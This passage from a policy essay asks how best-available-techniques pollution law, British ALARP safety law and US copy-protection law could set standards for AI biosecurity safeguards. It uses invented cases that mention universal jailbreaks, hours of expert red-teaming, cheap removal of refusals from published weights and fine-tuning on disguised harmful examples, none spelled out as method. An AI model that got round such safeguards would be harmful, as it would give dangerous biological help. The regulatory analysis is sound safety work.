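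A publisher might still read Measure 5.1's reference to the release strategy as permission to do less, which is the same problem as with the similar phrase in recital 12 of the EU ban. Requiring stronger safeguards from a publisher fits the rest of the Code much better, since Commitment 5 exists to keep risks acceptable. On that reading, case C also fails under Commitment 4 unless the developer can justify treating the model's full biological abilities as an acceptable risk.

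A negligence claim in case C would also look stronger than a comparison with other open models suggests, because the claimant could name precautions that were available and affordable, as in *The T.J. Hooper*. The developer could have filtered the training data at little cost or kept the model on its own computers. The claimant would still have to show that the missing precaution made a difference, however, and filtering might not have prevented the harm.

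### When the best defence is still weak

The main objection to a state-of-the-art duty is that it guarantees only relative protection. The University of Wuppertal contrasts such a duty with an absolute requirement, such as completely enclosing a hazardous process.

Developers can't easily lower the state of the art by all cutting back on safeguards at once, because a technique that has worked remains available after companies stop using it. But the protection it gives can decline. If attackers learn to get past every known filter, a developer that uses the best one still matches the state of the art.

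The small number of companies makes the problem worse. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of that part of the Code said they had assumed its rules for the most capable models would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. In a group that small, progress on safeguards may depend on one or two companies. If they invest in something else, the standard may not rise for a year while the models become more dangerous.

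A legislature can respond by adding a test of results. Suppose a law requires hosted models with a certain biological capability to match the best proven safeguards and also to withstand 100 hours of expert attack. These invented figures show how the two requirements would work together:

| Year | Best safeguard withstands | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 hours | Nobody may release such a model |
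| 2 | 150 hours | Developers may release if they come close to 150 hours |
| 3 | 400 hours | A developer still at 150 hours has to improve |

In the first year, only the results test protects the public, since a comparison would let the best developer go ahead. By the third year, the results test is easy to pass, and the comparison forces developers to adopt better techniques. The results test alone would have let every developer stop at 100 hours, even if a filter that lasted four times as long cost almost nothing.

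Instead of waiting out the first year, a developer could remove the dangerous biology from its model, or offer the full version only to vetted laboratories, much as Anthropic has offered less restricted models to selected partners. These options weaken the objection, which developers could raise against any floor, that an arbitrary number amounts to a ban for the first year.

Such a law would have to make the two requirements independent. If a statute lists the state of the art, cost and risk as factors to weigh together, as the GDPR does, a court could decide that excellent effort makes up for a high remaining risk. If the statute makes acceptable risk a separate condition, a developer that has done everything anyone knows how to do can still be refused permission.

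## What would a best-available-techniques rule require?

A duty to match the state of the art requires somebody to determine what the state of the art is. Pollution law does this under a standard called best available techniques (BAT). Officials find out how well the cleanest plants in an industry perform and write that performance into the other plants' permits. The main EU version is in *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), usually called the Industrial Emissions Directive, which legislators tightened in 2024.

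### From factory data to a permit

Article 3 of the Directive defines each word of the phrase separately:

- "Techniques" means both the technology and the way an operator designs, builds, maintains, runs and closes a plant.
- "Available" means that a technique is developed enough for the industry to use under economically and technically viable conditions. It can come from outside the EU, as long as the operator can reasonably get hold of it.
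- "Best" means most effective in protecting the environment as a whole, including human health and the climate.

These definitions would suit AI safeguards fairly well. "Techniques" would cover both a filter and how quickly the developer repairs it. "Available" would stop a developer from rejecting a method merely because a rival invented it, though a method the rival kept secret might not qualify. The phrase "as a whole" matters because reducing one harm can cause another. A factory can clean its smoke by putting the residue in a river, and an AI developer can stop misuse by refusing to help any biologist.

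To find the best techniques, the European Commission organises an exchange of information with member states, industry, health and environmental campaigners, and the European Chemicals Agency. They compare the plants' emissions, the techniques that produce them, the costs and the side effects. The results go into a BAT reference document, which also describes promising techniques that aren't yet in commercial use. The Commission then adopts the most important parts, the "BAT conclusions", as a formal decision.

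The conclusions usually give a range of emissions. Suppose plants using the best techniques emit between 50 and 100 milligrams of a pollutant per cubic metre of gas. A permit then has to keep a plant at or below 100 in normal operation. Since the 2024 reform, the authority must also set the strictest limit the plant can achieve, and the operator has to analyse whether the plant could reach 50. Authorities previously set limits at the lenient end of the range, according to *3 main updates in the EU Directive on industrial pollution*, from the environmental news site EcoPolitic. The authority can't prescribe a technique, so a plant can comply by meeting the limit with its own invention.

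An authority can grant a derogation, which is permission to exceed the range, only if the plant's location, local environmental conditions or technical characteristics would make the cost of meeting the range disproportionately high compared with the environmental benefit. The authority must publish its reasoning in an annex to the permit and reassess the derogation at least every four years. It can't grant a derogation that would cause significant pollution.

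This process is slow. The exchange of information for one document can take up to four years, the Commission aims to review each document every eight years, and authorities then have four years to update permits. If engineers prove a technique just after a document comes out, it could take eight years to enter the next edition and another four to affect every permit.

### How an American official ranks the options

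The US Clean Air Act requires "best available control technology" for major new or expanded sources of pollution. The permitting authority determines the greatest achievable reduction case by case, considering costs and side effects. According to Stensvaag's *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act* (2012), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prefers a "top-down" procedure. This procedure replaced a "bottom-up" practice in which, according to the EPA (2015), the applicant proposed a base case and then argued against stricter alternatives.

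A draft manual from the EPA (1990) sets out five steps:

1. The applicant lists every available option, including techniques from abroad, techniques from similar industries, and combinations.
2. It removes options that can't work on this source, and documents the technical reasons.
3. It ranks the remaining options by how much pollution they prevent.
4. It considers the most effective option first. If the applicant shows that the energy, environmental or economic costs make this option unsuitable, and the authority agrees, they record the reason publicly and consider the next one.
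5. The most effective option that nobody has rejected becomes the basis for the permit.

An applicant that accepts the top option doesn't have to supply detailed cost figures for the others, so the paperwork slightly favours strong protection. Applicants don't have to wait for research, because a technique still in pilot testing doesn't count as "available", though they can ask to try one under a special waiver.

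The manual's example is a factory that coats electronic components. Its options include low-solvent coatings, a more efficient way of spraying, and equipment that captures the fumes. The applicant has to consider combinations of the three as well as each one alone. The applicant can't propose doing nothing, because state law in the example requires emissions to be cut by at least 75%. Similarly, under the federal definition, the "best" technology can never result in more pollution than certain existing national standards allow.

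### A draft determination for hosted models

Nobody appears to have proposed the full BAT procedure for AI safeguards, but developers and researchers have gathered some of the material for a first reference document. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes current, emerging and experimental safeguards along with their known limits. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists measures for general-purpose AI and labels some of them experimental, much as a BAT document separates established techniques from emerging ones. A regulator would still have to decide how well a developer's safeguards must perform.

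The draft below, including its figures, is invented. It covers hosted models that could give a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon. Officials have had the same testers attack every system under the same rules, and have ranked the results from best to worst.

| Candidate safeguard | Expert effort to breach | Biologists' legitimate requests refused | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that makes the model worse at dangerous biology | Unknown for large models | Unknown | Not yet available |
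| Filters that block all biology | 200 hours | 95% | Rejected because of the cost to science |
| Probe and filter together, with fast repairs and wider access for vetted laboratories | 60–120 hours | 4–10% | Selected |
| Separate filters on inputs and outputs | 25–50 hours | 8–12% | Less effective |
| Refusal training alone | Under 1 hour | 3% | Less effective |

The third column leaves out ordinary users on purpose. Under the European Union's Directive, an operator has to meet its limit where the pollution leaves the plant and can't count any dilution before that point. Averaging refusals over all users would be a similar dilution.

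The second row presents the hardest decision. Blocking all biology gives the most protection of the options ready to use, and an official who cared only about weapons would choose it. Combining it with full access for vetted laboratories would reduce the harm to science, but students and small laboratories that couldn't get vetted would still lose access. Under the ranking, an official who rejects the stronger option has to give a reason, which others can then challenge. The ranking doesn't settle how much biology is worth giving up for another 80 hours of resistance.

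The determination itself could be short:

- **Performance range:** skilled testers need 60 to 120 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and the service refuses no more than 10% of biologists' legitimate requests.
- **Repair:** the developer fixes a working universal jailbreak within three days or suspends the affected service.
- **Measurement:** several independent teams attack the complete service, and a separate panel of biologists tests it for false refusals.
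- **Choice of technique:** the developer may use any safeguards that achieve these results.
- **Review:** the determination expires after 12 months. Officials review it sooner if attackers defeat the selected technique or outside testers confirm a better one.

The permit has to set limits for both effort and refusals, because a developer could otherwise reach 120 hours by refusing more requests from biologists. In line with the 2024 reform, the official would ask each developer to aim for 120 hours within the limit on refusals and to explain any shortfall.

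Several teams are necessary because the time to a breach depends partly on luck. Suppose a safeguard takes 60 hours to breach on average, and the testers' chance of success is the same in every hour. One team would have about a 49% chance of breaching it within 40 hours, so a single result of 40 hours wouldn't prove that the safeguard falls below the range. Measurements of chimney emissions are also uncertain, and Article 15a of the Directive requires the Commission to set a method that takes this uncertainty into account.

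### Applying the determination to the three cases

Skilled testers need an average of 40 hours to breach the hosted model in case A. If several teams confirm that average, the safeguards fall short of the 60-hour minimum and the developer has to improve them. It would struggle to get a derogation, because efficient filters cost little and a shortage of money isn't among the permitted reasons. A derogation would make more sense for a separate version that only vetted hospital laboratories can use, since false refusals would do more harm there and fewer strangers could attack it.

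The determination doesn't settle case B, in which customers fine-tune the model on the developer's computers, because officials measured only unaltered models. Under the Directive, if no BAT conclusions cover an activity, the authority determines the best techniques itself after consulting the operator. The official could likewise repeat the five steps for fine-tuning services, ranking each set of controls by how well altered versions of the model withstood attack under it.

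The Directive also allows a single permit to cover several operators if the permit specifies each operator's responsibilities. In case B, the developer could be responsible for the filters and the customer for checking who uses its version.

The method fails in Case C, where the developer publishes the weights and anyone can remove the refusals for about $200. An official could list refusal training, special defences against tampering, and filtered training data. Suppose filtering works best and raises the attacker's cost to $2,000. Step 5 then makes it the best available technique. The developer complies with the law by applying it, but anyone with $2,000 and some skill can still restore the dangerous capability, so the rule doesn't protect people against a determined group.

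The official could avoid this by adding the option of keeping the weights private. But according to the EPA manual, the agency hasn't historically used the procedure to redefine what an applicant wants to build. An applicant who proposed a coal-fired power station didn't have to consider a gas turbine, even if the turbine would pollute less, although states could choose to consider more options. A publisher of weights could similarly argue that a hosted service is a different product. The EU definition of "techniques" covers how an operator designs and runs a plant, but it's far from obvious that a regulator could use it to require a different form of release.

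A BAT law for AI should therefore specify whether keeping the weights private counts as a technique. For a capability that could help kill thousands of people, there is a good case that it should, because hosting the model lets the developer control the filters and make repairs. For less dangerous capabilities, counting it could prevent many useful open releases for little benefit.

### When the best technique isn't good enough

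Article 18 of the Directive covers places that would stay too polluted even if every plant used the best available techniques. An environmental quality standard sets the conditions that a particular environment, such as a river, must meet at a given time. If meeting the standard takes more than those techniques can achieve, the permit must include additional measures to reduce the plant's contribution to the pollution.

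Suppose the legal limit for a chemical in a river is 10 micrograms per litre. The water already contains 4 when it reaches three factories. Each factory uses the best available techniques, so it is as clean as its industry can manage, but it still adds 3. That brings the total to 13, which is over the limit. To meet the limit, the factories can add only 6 between them, or 2 each. They might have to produce less or stop using the chemical.

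A risk floor for AI could work the same way. For example, it could bar anyone from offering a model with this biological capability if getting past or removing its safeguards costs less than $5,000. That figure is illustrative and probably too low. The safeguards in case A cost $6,000 to breach, so case A meets the floor even though it falls below the BAT range. The publisher in case C can comply with BAT and still miss the floor by a wide margin. Its additional measures could be to remove the biological capability more thoroughly or to offer the model only as a hosted service.

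Article 18 also accounts for the combined pollution from several sources, which comparing individual plants does not. If each of ten hosted models had an independent 1% chance per year of giving a dangerous group the help it needed, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be 9.6%. A 1% risk per model might therefore be acceptable with one model on the market but not with ten.

A new factory on a polluted river can face stricter conditions because of the pollution already there. The marginal-risk argument for open models has the opposite effect, since a publisher cites existing dangerous models to justify releasing another. The river comparison fits hosted models better, because each new service gives attackers another set of safeguards to try.

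Article 18 would need some changes before it could serve as a floor for AI. It requires additional measures "with a view to reducing" a plant's contribution, but doesn't say outright that the authority must refuse a permit if those measures fall short. An AI law should say so, as Germany's rule for nuclear plants does. The floor would also have to rely on a substitute measure, such as the cost of a breach, because nobody can directly measure the risk that someone will use a model to build a weapon, as officials can measure pollution by sampling a river. That substitute could be wrong.

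The closest existing proposal for AI is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for US federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. A regulator would set safety standards based on industry practice, the government's technical analysis and independent research, and could never lower them. If the standards were inadequate against an imminent threat, the government could use emergency powers, subject to prompt court review.

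A rule that standards can never fall would affect AI differently from pollution. A chimney filter that removes 99% of the dust this year can do so next year if the operator maintains it, so keeping the old standard is fairly easy. But if attackers learned to breach even the best AI safeguard in less time than the standard required it to hold, nobody could release a model covered by the standard until defences improved enough to meet it again. The rule would do less good if the first standard was too low, or if the standard let developers keep using listed measures that had stopped working.

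### Can the method cope with attackers?

The EU has already applied BAT to smart meters, a technology that people attack. The European Commission's 2012 recommendation *on preparations for the roll-out of smart metering systems* adapted the definition to techniques that prevent or reduce risks to privacy, personal data and security. Smart meters send information about a household's energy use, so a poorly secured one could expose people's habits or let someone interfere with the system. The Commission wanted governments and industry to help determine the best techniques for each basic function of a meter.

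That precedent shows legislators can use BAT for security, but it also suggests the process can be slow. *Cybersecurity in Clean Energy Package* (2024), from CEER, the association of European energy regulators, dates the resulting reference document to November 2016, more than four and a half years after the recommendation. By comparison, Anthropic moved from its first published filters to a much cheaper and stronger system in about a year.

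AI standards have also been slow. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), two European standards bodies, adopted exceptional measures to get standards for the AI Act ready by the end of 2026. One measure was to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts.

A regulator wouldn't have to copy the EU's timetable. The most capable models come from a few developers, so an exchange of information could take only weeks. Officials could also use the American approach and decide what to require for each application without waiting for a reference document. This would be faster, but two officials might reach different decisions on similar models, and the regulator would need enough experts to challenge what developers told it.

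A deeper problem is that attackers adapt to safeguards, while sulphur dioxide behaves the same way whether or not a chimney has a filter. The Directive's emission ranges apply under "normal operating conditions", with separate permit terms for leaks and malfunctions. An AI safeguard's performance matters most under attack, so its performance range has to come from tests against adaptive attackers. That range stops being reliable when attackers' methods improve.

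The Directive also requires operators to report monitoring results at least once a year, and authorities to reconsider a permit if operational safety requires other techniques. If a breach of the permit poses an immediate danger to human health, the operator must suspend operation of the relevant part of the plant without delay until it complies again. A similar rule for hosted models could require a developer to switch off a model's biology functions while fixing a universal jailbreak.

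Publishing the best defences might also help attackers defeat them. The European Union publishes its BAT reference documents but limits access to the commercially sensitive data behind them. Companies can share such data with the Commission, and with national and EU officials who have signed confidentiality agreements. Others normally receive it only in a form that doesn't identify the plant it came from. Representatives of campaign groups and industry associations may see the full details under a confidentiality agreement if the information exchange wouldn't work otherwise.

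An AI regulator could put working jailbreaks, filter settings and unrepaired weaknesses in a confidential annex. The public document would state the required performance, explain how testers measured it and describe the defences in general terms. That description would probably reveal little, since Anthropic has already published descriptions of its filters. Some independent researchers should have access to the annex so that they can check the evidence. Otherwise, the public would have to trust conclusions reached by officials and the companies they regulate.

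The Directive's ban on prescribing techniques is useful here too. If a law named one filter design, every developer would have a reason to adopt it, and a single new jailbreak might work on all their models. A law that requires a level of performance instead leaves developers free to build different defences and replace them without waiting for a new determination.

A best-available-techniques rule also gives developers a reason to hide good results. If a developer shows that its safeguards can withstand 150 hours of attack, officials may require 150 hours in its next permit. The developer might still share the result if it expected the stricter standard to cost its rivals more. A regulator shouldn't count on that, and would do better to base the performance range on tests it commissions than on figures that developers volunteer.

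## What would "as low as reasonably practicable" require?

The central standard in British safety law starts from the danger itself, whereas a best-available-techniques rule starts from what the best companies in an industry achieve. The British standard requires a company to keep reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Safety engineers call that level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, while statutes usually say "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats the two phrases as equivalent.

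### From a mine roof to gross disproportion

The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every underground travelling road secure. An owner who failed could escape civil liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to prevent the failure, according to CASCAIDr's case summary *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the amount of risk against the money, time and trouble of the precaution, and may leave the precaution out only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

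ALARP is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. If a precaution costs £3 million and prevents £2 million worth of harm, an ordinary analysis would reject it. Under ALARP the company probably still has to take it, because a cost of 1.5 times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

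UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views held by a pipeline industry body, puts the test as a formula. A company can leave out a measure if

costs ÷ benefits > disproportion factor.

HSE has no formula for the factor and reports no authoritative guidance from the courts. As a rule of thumb, its nuclear inspectors have started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. A company therefore has to spend more for each unit of benefit when the danger is greater.

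Most companies never have to do this calculation, because HSE usually compares their precautions with "good practice", meaning standards it has recognised as satisfying the law. With a new technology, a company follows whatever good practice applies and then considers what more it could do. HSE presumes that the company will take those further measures unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate.

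Under an "as low as reasonably practicable" rule, a regulator would have to consider what strong filters cost and how much risk they remove before requiring them. Other AI developers wouldn't automatically have to adopt these filters just because two leading developers use them, as they might under a state-of-the-art rule. But good filters are now cheap to run, so a developer without them would still have trouble defending itself.

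Even the word "gross" is disputed. In *Baker v Quantum* (2011), a case about knitting-factory workers' hearing loss, Lord Mance of the UK Supreme Court called a requirement of "substantial disproportion" an unjustified gloss on the statute. He made the remark in passing, and HSE's guidance still uses the stricter test. But the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which reviewed British nuclear regulation, found that many in the industry blamed the current reading of ALARP for a culture of risk aversion. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) expects one of the taskforce's final recommendations to affect safety law well beyond nuclear power. The government plans to complete all the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. A legislature that borrowed ALARP for AI now would do better to define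 the required disproportion itself than to rely on British practice staying the same.

### Three regions of risk

HSE also sorts risks by size into three regions. According to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major industrial hazards, this scheme began with nuclear power stations. The figures below are one person's yearly chances of death. Risktec, a risk consultancy, describes them as generally accepted for hazardous industries.

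| Region | Worker | Member of the public | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Show that the risk is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Keep the risk low |

The limit of the unacceptable region is a risk floor. If a factory exposes its neighbours to a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of death, its owner can't justify running it that way by proving that every remaining precaution would be ruinously expensive. The gross disproportion test alone has no such limit. The regions come from HSE's guidance, while the general duties in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 are qualified only by the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". A legislature that wanted a floor for AI should therefore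 put one in the statute.

It couldn't simply copy these numbers, because a risk of catastrophe can fall within limits on individual risk. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people at random in a country of 60 million. Each resident's yearly chance of dying in it is 1 in 6 million, which falls in the broadly acceptable region, but few people would accept the risk of such an attack on those grounds. HSE tells companies to consider the extent and severity of major accidents as well as individual risk, and UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020) treats this "societal risk" under a separate heading.

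A floor for AI would have to limit the chance of the event itself. For example, the law could forbid a release that creates more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack killing at least 1,000 people. Choosing that number is as much a political decision as a technical one. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the nuclear taskforce wanted the government, rather than individual regulators, to define the national standard for tolerable risk.

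### Who has to prove what

Section 3 of the 1974 Act requires employers to run their businesses so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, they don't expose people they don't employ to risks to their health or safety. The wording doesn't limit this duty to factories, and it might cover an AI company operating in Britain, though a court could hesitate to apply it when a third party commits the harmful act.

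*R v EGS Ltd* (2009) shows what a prosecution must prove. A nine-year-old boy reached through the gap beside an electric gate, pressed the exit button on the inside, and died when the opening gate crushed him. EGS had installed the components that operated the gate. The trial judge dismissed a charge against the company partly because the prosecution hadn't shown that the risk was foreseeable, but the Court of Appeal ruled that the prosecution didn't have to show this. The prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company exposed people to a risk that was more than trivial or fanciful, but it doesn't have to prove that the company caused the death.

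The company then has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, but only on the balance of probabilities (Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, section 40). In 1975 the minister Harold Walker refused a request to reverse this rule, because companies would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975).

A prosecutor has more to prove when nobody has been hurt yet. The Court of Appeal quoted Lord Hope's explanation in an earlier case that an accident is often enough to show there was a risk, while a risk that hasn't yet led to one has to be identified and proved. An AI regulator acting before an attack would therefore need evidence that the model gives substantial dangerous help and that people can get past its safeguards. The developer would then have to justify leaving out a better safeguard, and would lose on that point if there wasn't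 enough evidence, as will often happen with rare attacks.

### Misuse that nobody could foresee

Foreseeability matters to the company's defence. In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990), Lord Goff said that a court must weigh the likelihood of a danger against the means and cost of removing it. A company doesn't have to spend heavily to prevent a danger that nobody could reasonably have expected.

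The Court of Appeal followed this approach in *R v HTM* (2006), which CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act* describes. Two traffic-management workers died when equipment they were moving touched overhead power cables. Their employer wanted to show that it had trained them and couldn't have foreseen what they would do. The court allowed the evidence and left the jury to decide whether the company had done enough.

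An AI developer couldn't defend itself by claiming that jailbreaks in general were unforeseeable, since developers pay people to look for them. Even if it could prove that a particular jailbreak was unforeseeable, that shouldn't be enough, just as a shopkeeper has good reason to lock every window without knowing which one a burglar will choose. The defence would be stronger if a model turned out to help with a kind of harm that no expert had connected with it, at least until someone reported the problem.

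What a company should have foreseen can also depend on what it knew. In *Baker v Quantum*, two of the employers had followed official guidance on noise and were not liable for failing to do more before 1990. Two others understood the danger better by the early 1980s, and the court held them liable in negligence from 1985. By the same reasoning, a developer whose testers keep breaking its safeguards couldn't rely on the industry's general ignorance. That rule would give developers a reason not to test, so an ALARP law for AI would need a separate duty to look for weaknesses.

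### What the calculation depends on

Suppose a safeguard costs £20 million a year and halves the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people, and that avoiding one death is worth £2 million. These figures are invented.

If the chance of an attack starts at 1 in 10,000, the safeguard lowers it to 1 in 20,000. On average that avoids 0.05 deaths a year, which is worth £0.1 million. The cost is then 200 times the benefit. The ratio changes in proportion to the starting chance:

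| Yearly chance of an attack before the safeguard | Average deaths avoided per year | Value of the benefit | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | £0.1 million | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | £1 million | 20 |
| 1 in 500 | 1 | £2 million | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | £10 million | 2 |

With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer has to pay for the safeguard if the starting chance of an attack is at least 1 in 500. With a factor of 2, it has to pay only if the chance is at least 1 in 100. Nobody can measure the chance of such an attack well enough to tell 1 in 500 from 1 in 100. No AI-assisted attack on that scale has happened, and expert estimates could easily differ by a factor of 100.

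The value of a death avoided affects the ratios much less than the probability does. British officials call it the value of preventing a fatality. It reflects what society wants to spend on reducing small risks to many people, and the UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends basing it on evidence. The £2 million is a round assumption, not the official value, which changes over time. HSE's guidance assumes that it rises with income per person, which meant about 2% a year at the time of writing. Doubling the value to £4 million would halve the ratios, to 100 in the first row and 1 in the last, while the disagreement about probability changes them a hundredfold.

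To deal with weak numbers, HSE expects a company to vary its assumptions and see whether the answer changes, especially if the company is using the calculation to avoid a precaution. A developer that assumed a chance of 1 in 10,000 would have to show what happens at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. HSE also doesn't let a company rely on the calculation alone or use it to undermine good practice. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE explains that a company should subtract any savings from the cost. If the new safeguard also cut fraud by £5 million a year, its net cost would be £15 million.

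### Applying the test to the three cases

The calculation is much clearer when a safeguard is cheap. Suppose that in case A, where the model runs on the developer's computers and takes 40 hours to breach, a better filter costs £1 million a year and also halves the chance of an attack. With a factor of 10, the developer has to install it even if the starting chance is only 1 in 10,000. A £20 million programme of human monitoring is harder to require on the same evidence. Under HSE's approach, though, a company that can't reasonably make a full upgrade may still have to make a partial one.

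The harm from false refusals, such as a virologist's lost research, is harder to fit into the test, because *Edwards* concerned the owner's own sacrifice and HSE describes costs mainly as the resources that go into a precaution. *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), which Lord Mance discussed in *Baker*, may allow courts to consider it. A rare geological fault that nobody could detect had brought down a mine roof. The judges decided that the owner didn't have to prop every roof, partly because props would have protected the miners incompletely and given them a false sense of security. A court that can count those disadvantages could presumably count blocked research too, but legislators should make this explicit in an AI law.

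ALARP is easier to apply to sexual images in one respect, because the misuse happens often enough to be counted. If a £2 million filter prevents 50,000 non-consensual images a year, it costs £40 per image. A court could decide that £40 isn't grossly disproportionate without putting an exact value on the harm.

In case B, the developer runs the fine-tuning service and the customers supply the training examples, so each has some control. Section 4 of the 1974 Act deals with buildings where control is similarly divided. Lord Jauncey said in *Austin Rover* that what each person has to do depends on how much control they have and how they could reasonably expect others to use the place, according to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2016). A similar AI rule would make the customer responsible for deciding who can use its version, while the developer would remain responsible for screening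 the examples and testing the altered model. The developer couldn't call disguised harmful examples unforeseeable, because researchers have already shown that they work.

In case C, someone can remove the model's refusals for about $200 once the developer publishes the weights. Filtering the training data would probably count as reasonably practicable, since O'Brien and colleagues found that it added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. But not publishing the weights would reduce the risk more than any other available measure.

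Keeping a model's weights private looks like a practicable measure under section 40, where the test is whether the accused could reasonably have done more. A publisher could object that this isn't a precaution, because open release is the activity it wants to carry on. HSE accepts that no activity is free of risk unless it stops, which suggests that ALARP normally governs how a company does something rather than whether it does it. However, a company can supply the same model through a hosted service. Section 40's broad wording also makes the case for counting private weights as a precaution stronger than it would be under the American pollution rules, where officials haven't usually required applicants to redefine their projects.

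Suppose publication raises the yearly chance of the same attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Keeping the weights private would then prevent an average of nine deaths a year, valued at £18 million. With a factor of 10, the developer would have to keep them private unless doing so cost more than £180 million a year. If both chances were 100 times smaller, the limit would fall to £1.8 million, and the publisher of a popular model could probably show a larger sacrifice. Much of that sacrifice would fall on users, such as hospitals that want to process confidential records on their own computers, so the law would again have to specify whose losses count.

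If the law also included the 1 in 10,000 floor suggested earlier, a release that raised the chance to 1 in 100 would be illegal no matter how much the publisher stood to lose.

### ALARP and frontier AI

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recommend ALARP for frontier AI as part of a wider argument that developers should learn more from safety engineering. Engineers assess risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. If a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of that harm would seem infinite, and no amount of precaution would be enough. Feakins and colleagues argue that ALARP eases this problem because a developer can stop when further improvement would be grossly disproportionate.

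Comparing a safeguard's cost with its benefit only works if the developer can put a limit on the value of the benefit. At £2 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would count as a loss of £16,000 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance of that by one in a billion would be worth £16 million, so a £20 million safeguard would cost only 1.25 times its benefit. Nobody could show whether a safeguard had an effect that small. If the loss were infinite, no cost could be disproportionate to it. For the most extreme harms, a limit on which models a developer may release seems more useful than this calculation.

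For large but finite harms, ALARP has an advantage over comparing developers with each other, because it can require a developer to spend more when risk rises, even if none of its rivals has improved. If a new model doubles the chance of an attack, the benefit of a safeguard that halves that chance also doubles. HSE likewise expects stronger controls when sound evidence shows that a danger is greater than previously thought, and allows weaker ones when it shows the danger is smaller.

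Attackers make the benefit harder to estimate because they adapt to a developer's filters. If attackers need six months to get round the £20 million safeguard, and the developer needs another six to restore it, the safeguard works for only half the year. With a starting chance of 1 in 100, its benefit falls from £10 million to £5 million, and the ratio of cost to benefit rises from 2 to 4. The developer might then use the safeguard's weakness as a reason not to buy it. Spending a little more on faster repairs may be better, so the law should require developers to assess the filter and the repairs together.

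Feakins and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. They note that engineers have traditionally kept safety arguments separate from security arguments, and that many quantitative methods may struggle with a technology as uncertain as frontier AI. Their example of reducing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is qualitative. It assumes that developers can't completely remove the dangerous knowledge from the training data, then adds refusal training and further training in how to handle harmful requests. That sequence makes sense for a hosted model, but in case C an attacker could undo the later steps with few resources.

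They also describe a "risk owner", who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In AI this would usually be the developer, which has an obvious interest in a low estimate of the risk. In the calculation above, choosing 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100 saves it £20 million a year. Feakins and colleagues warn about "paper safety", where a company produces documents merely to approve what it already wants to do. A calculation that includes an unmeasurable number seems especially vulnerable to this.

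Section 40 helps because a developer that can't support its low estimate of the chance of an attack hasn't proved its defence. A regulator could go further and publish a cautious starting probability for each level of dangerous capability. Developers would have to use that figure unless independent evidence supported a lower one. They would still estimate the costs, which they know far better than the chance of an attack.

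## How do other laws judge protections that people try to break?

Pollution law and mine safety law offer limited guidance on attackers, but other laws deal with protections that people try to break. One of them, copyright law, uses the word "effective", and courts have had to decide whether a measure that almost anyone can defeat still counts as effective.

### Copy protection

Film studios scramble DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS) so that only licensed players can play them. In September 1999, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, Jon Johansen, and two others took apart a licensed player and worked out how CSS operated, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*. A program called DeCSS, which unscrambles the films, was soon available online.

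Section 1201 of title 17 of the US Code forbids people to bypass a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*). It also forbids supplying tools for doing so, and film studios used it to sue people who had posted DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs protected by the CSS encryption system, on a website. The defendants argued that CSS was too weak to be effective, but a federal judge in New York rejected that argument in 2000. Under the statute, a measure is effective if, in the ordinary course of its operation, people need a key or process authorised by the copyright owner to reach the work. CSS meets that test when nobody is running a program like DeCSS. The judge added that if only unbroken measures counted, the law would protect only the measures that didn't need its help. An appeals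 court upheld the decision in 2001.

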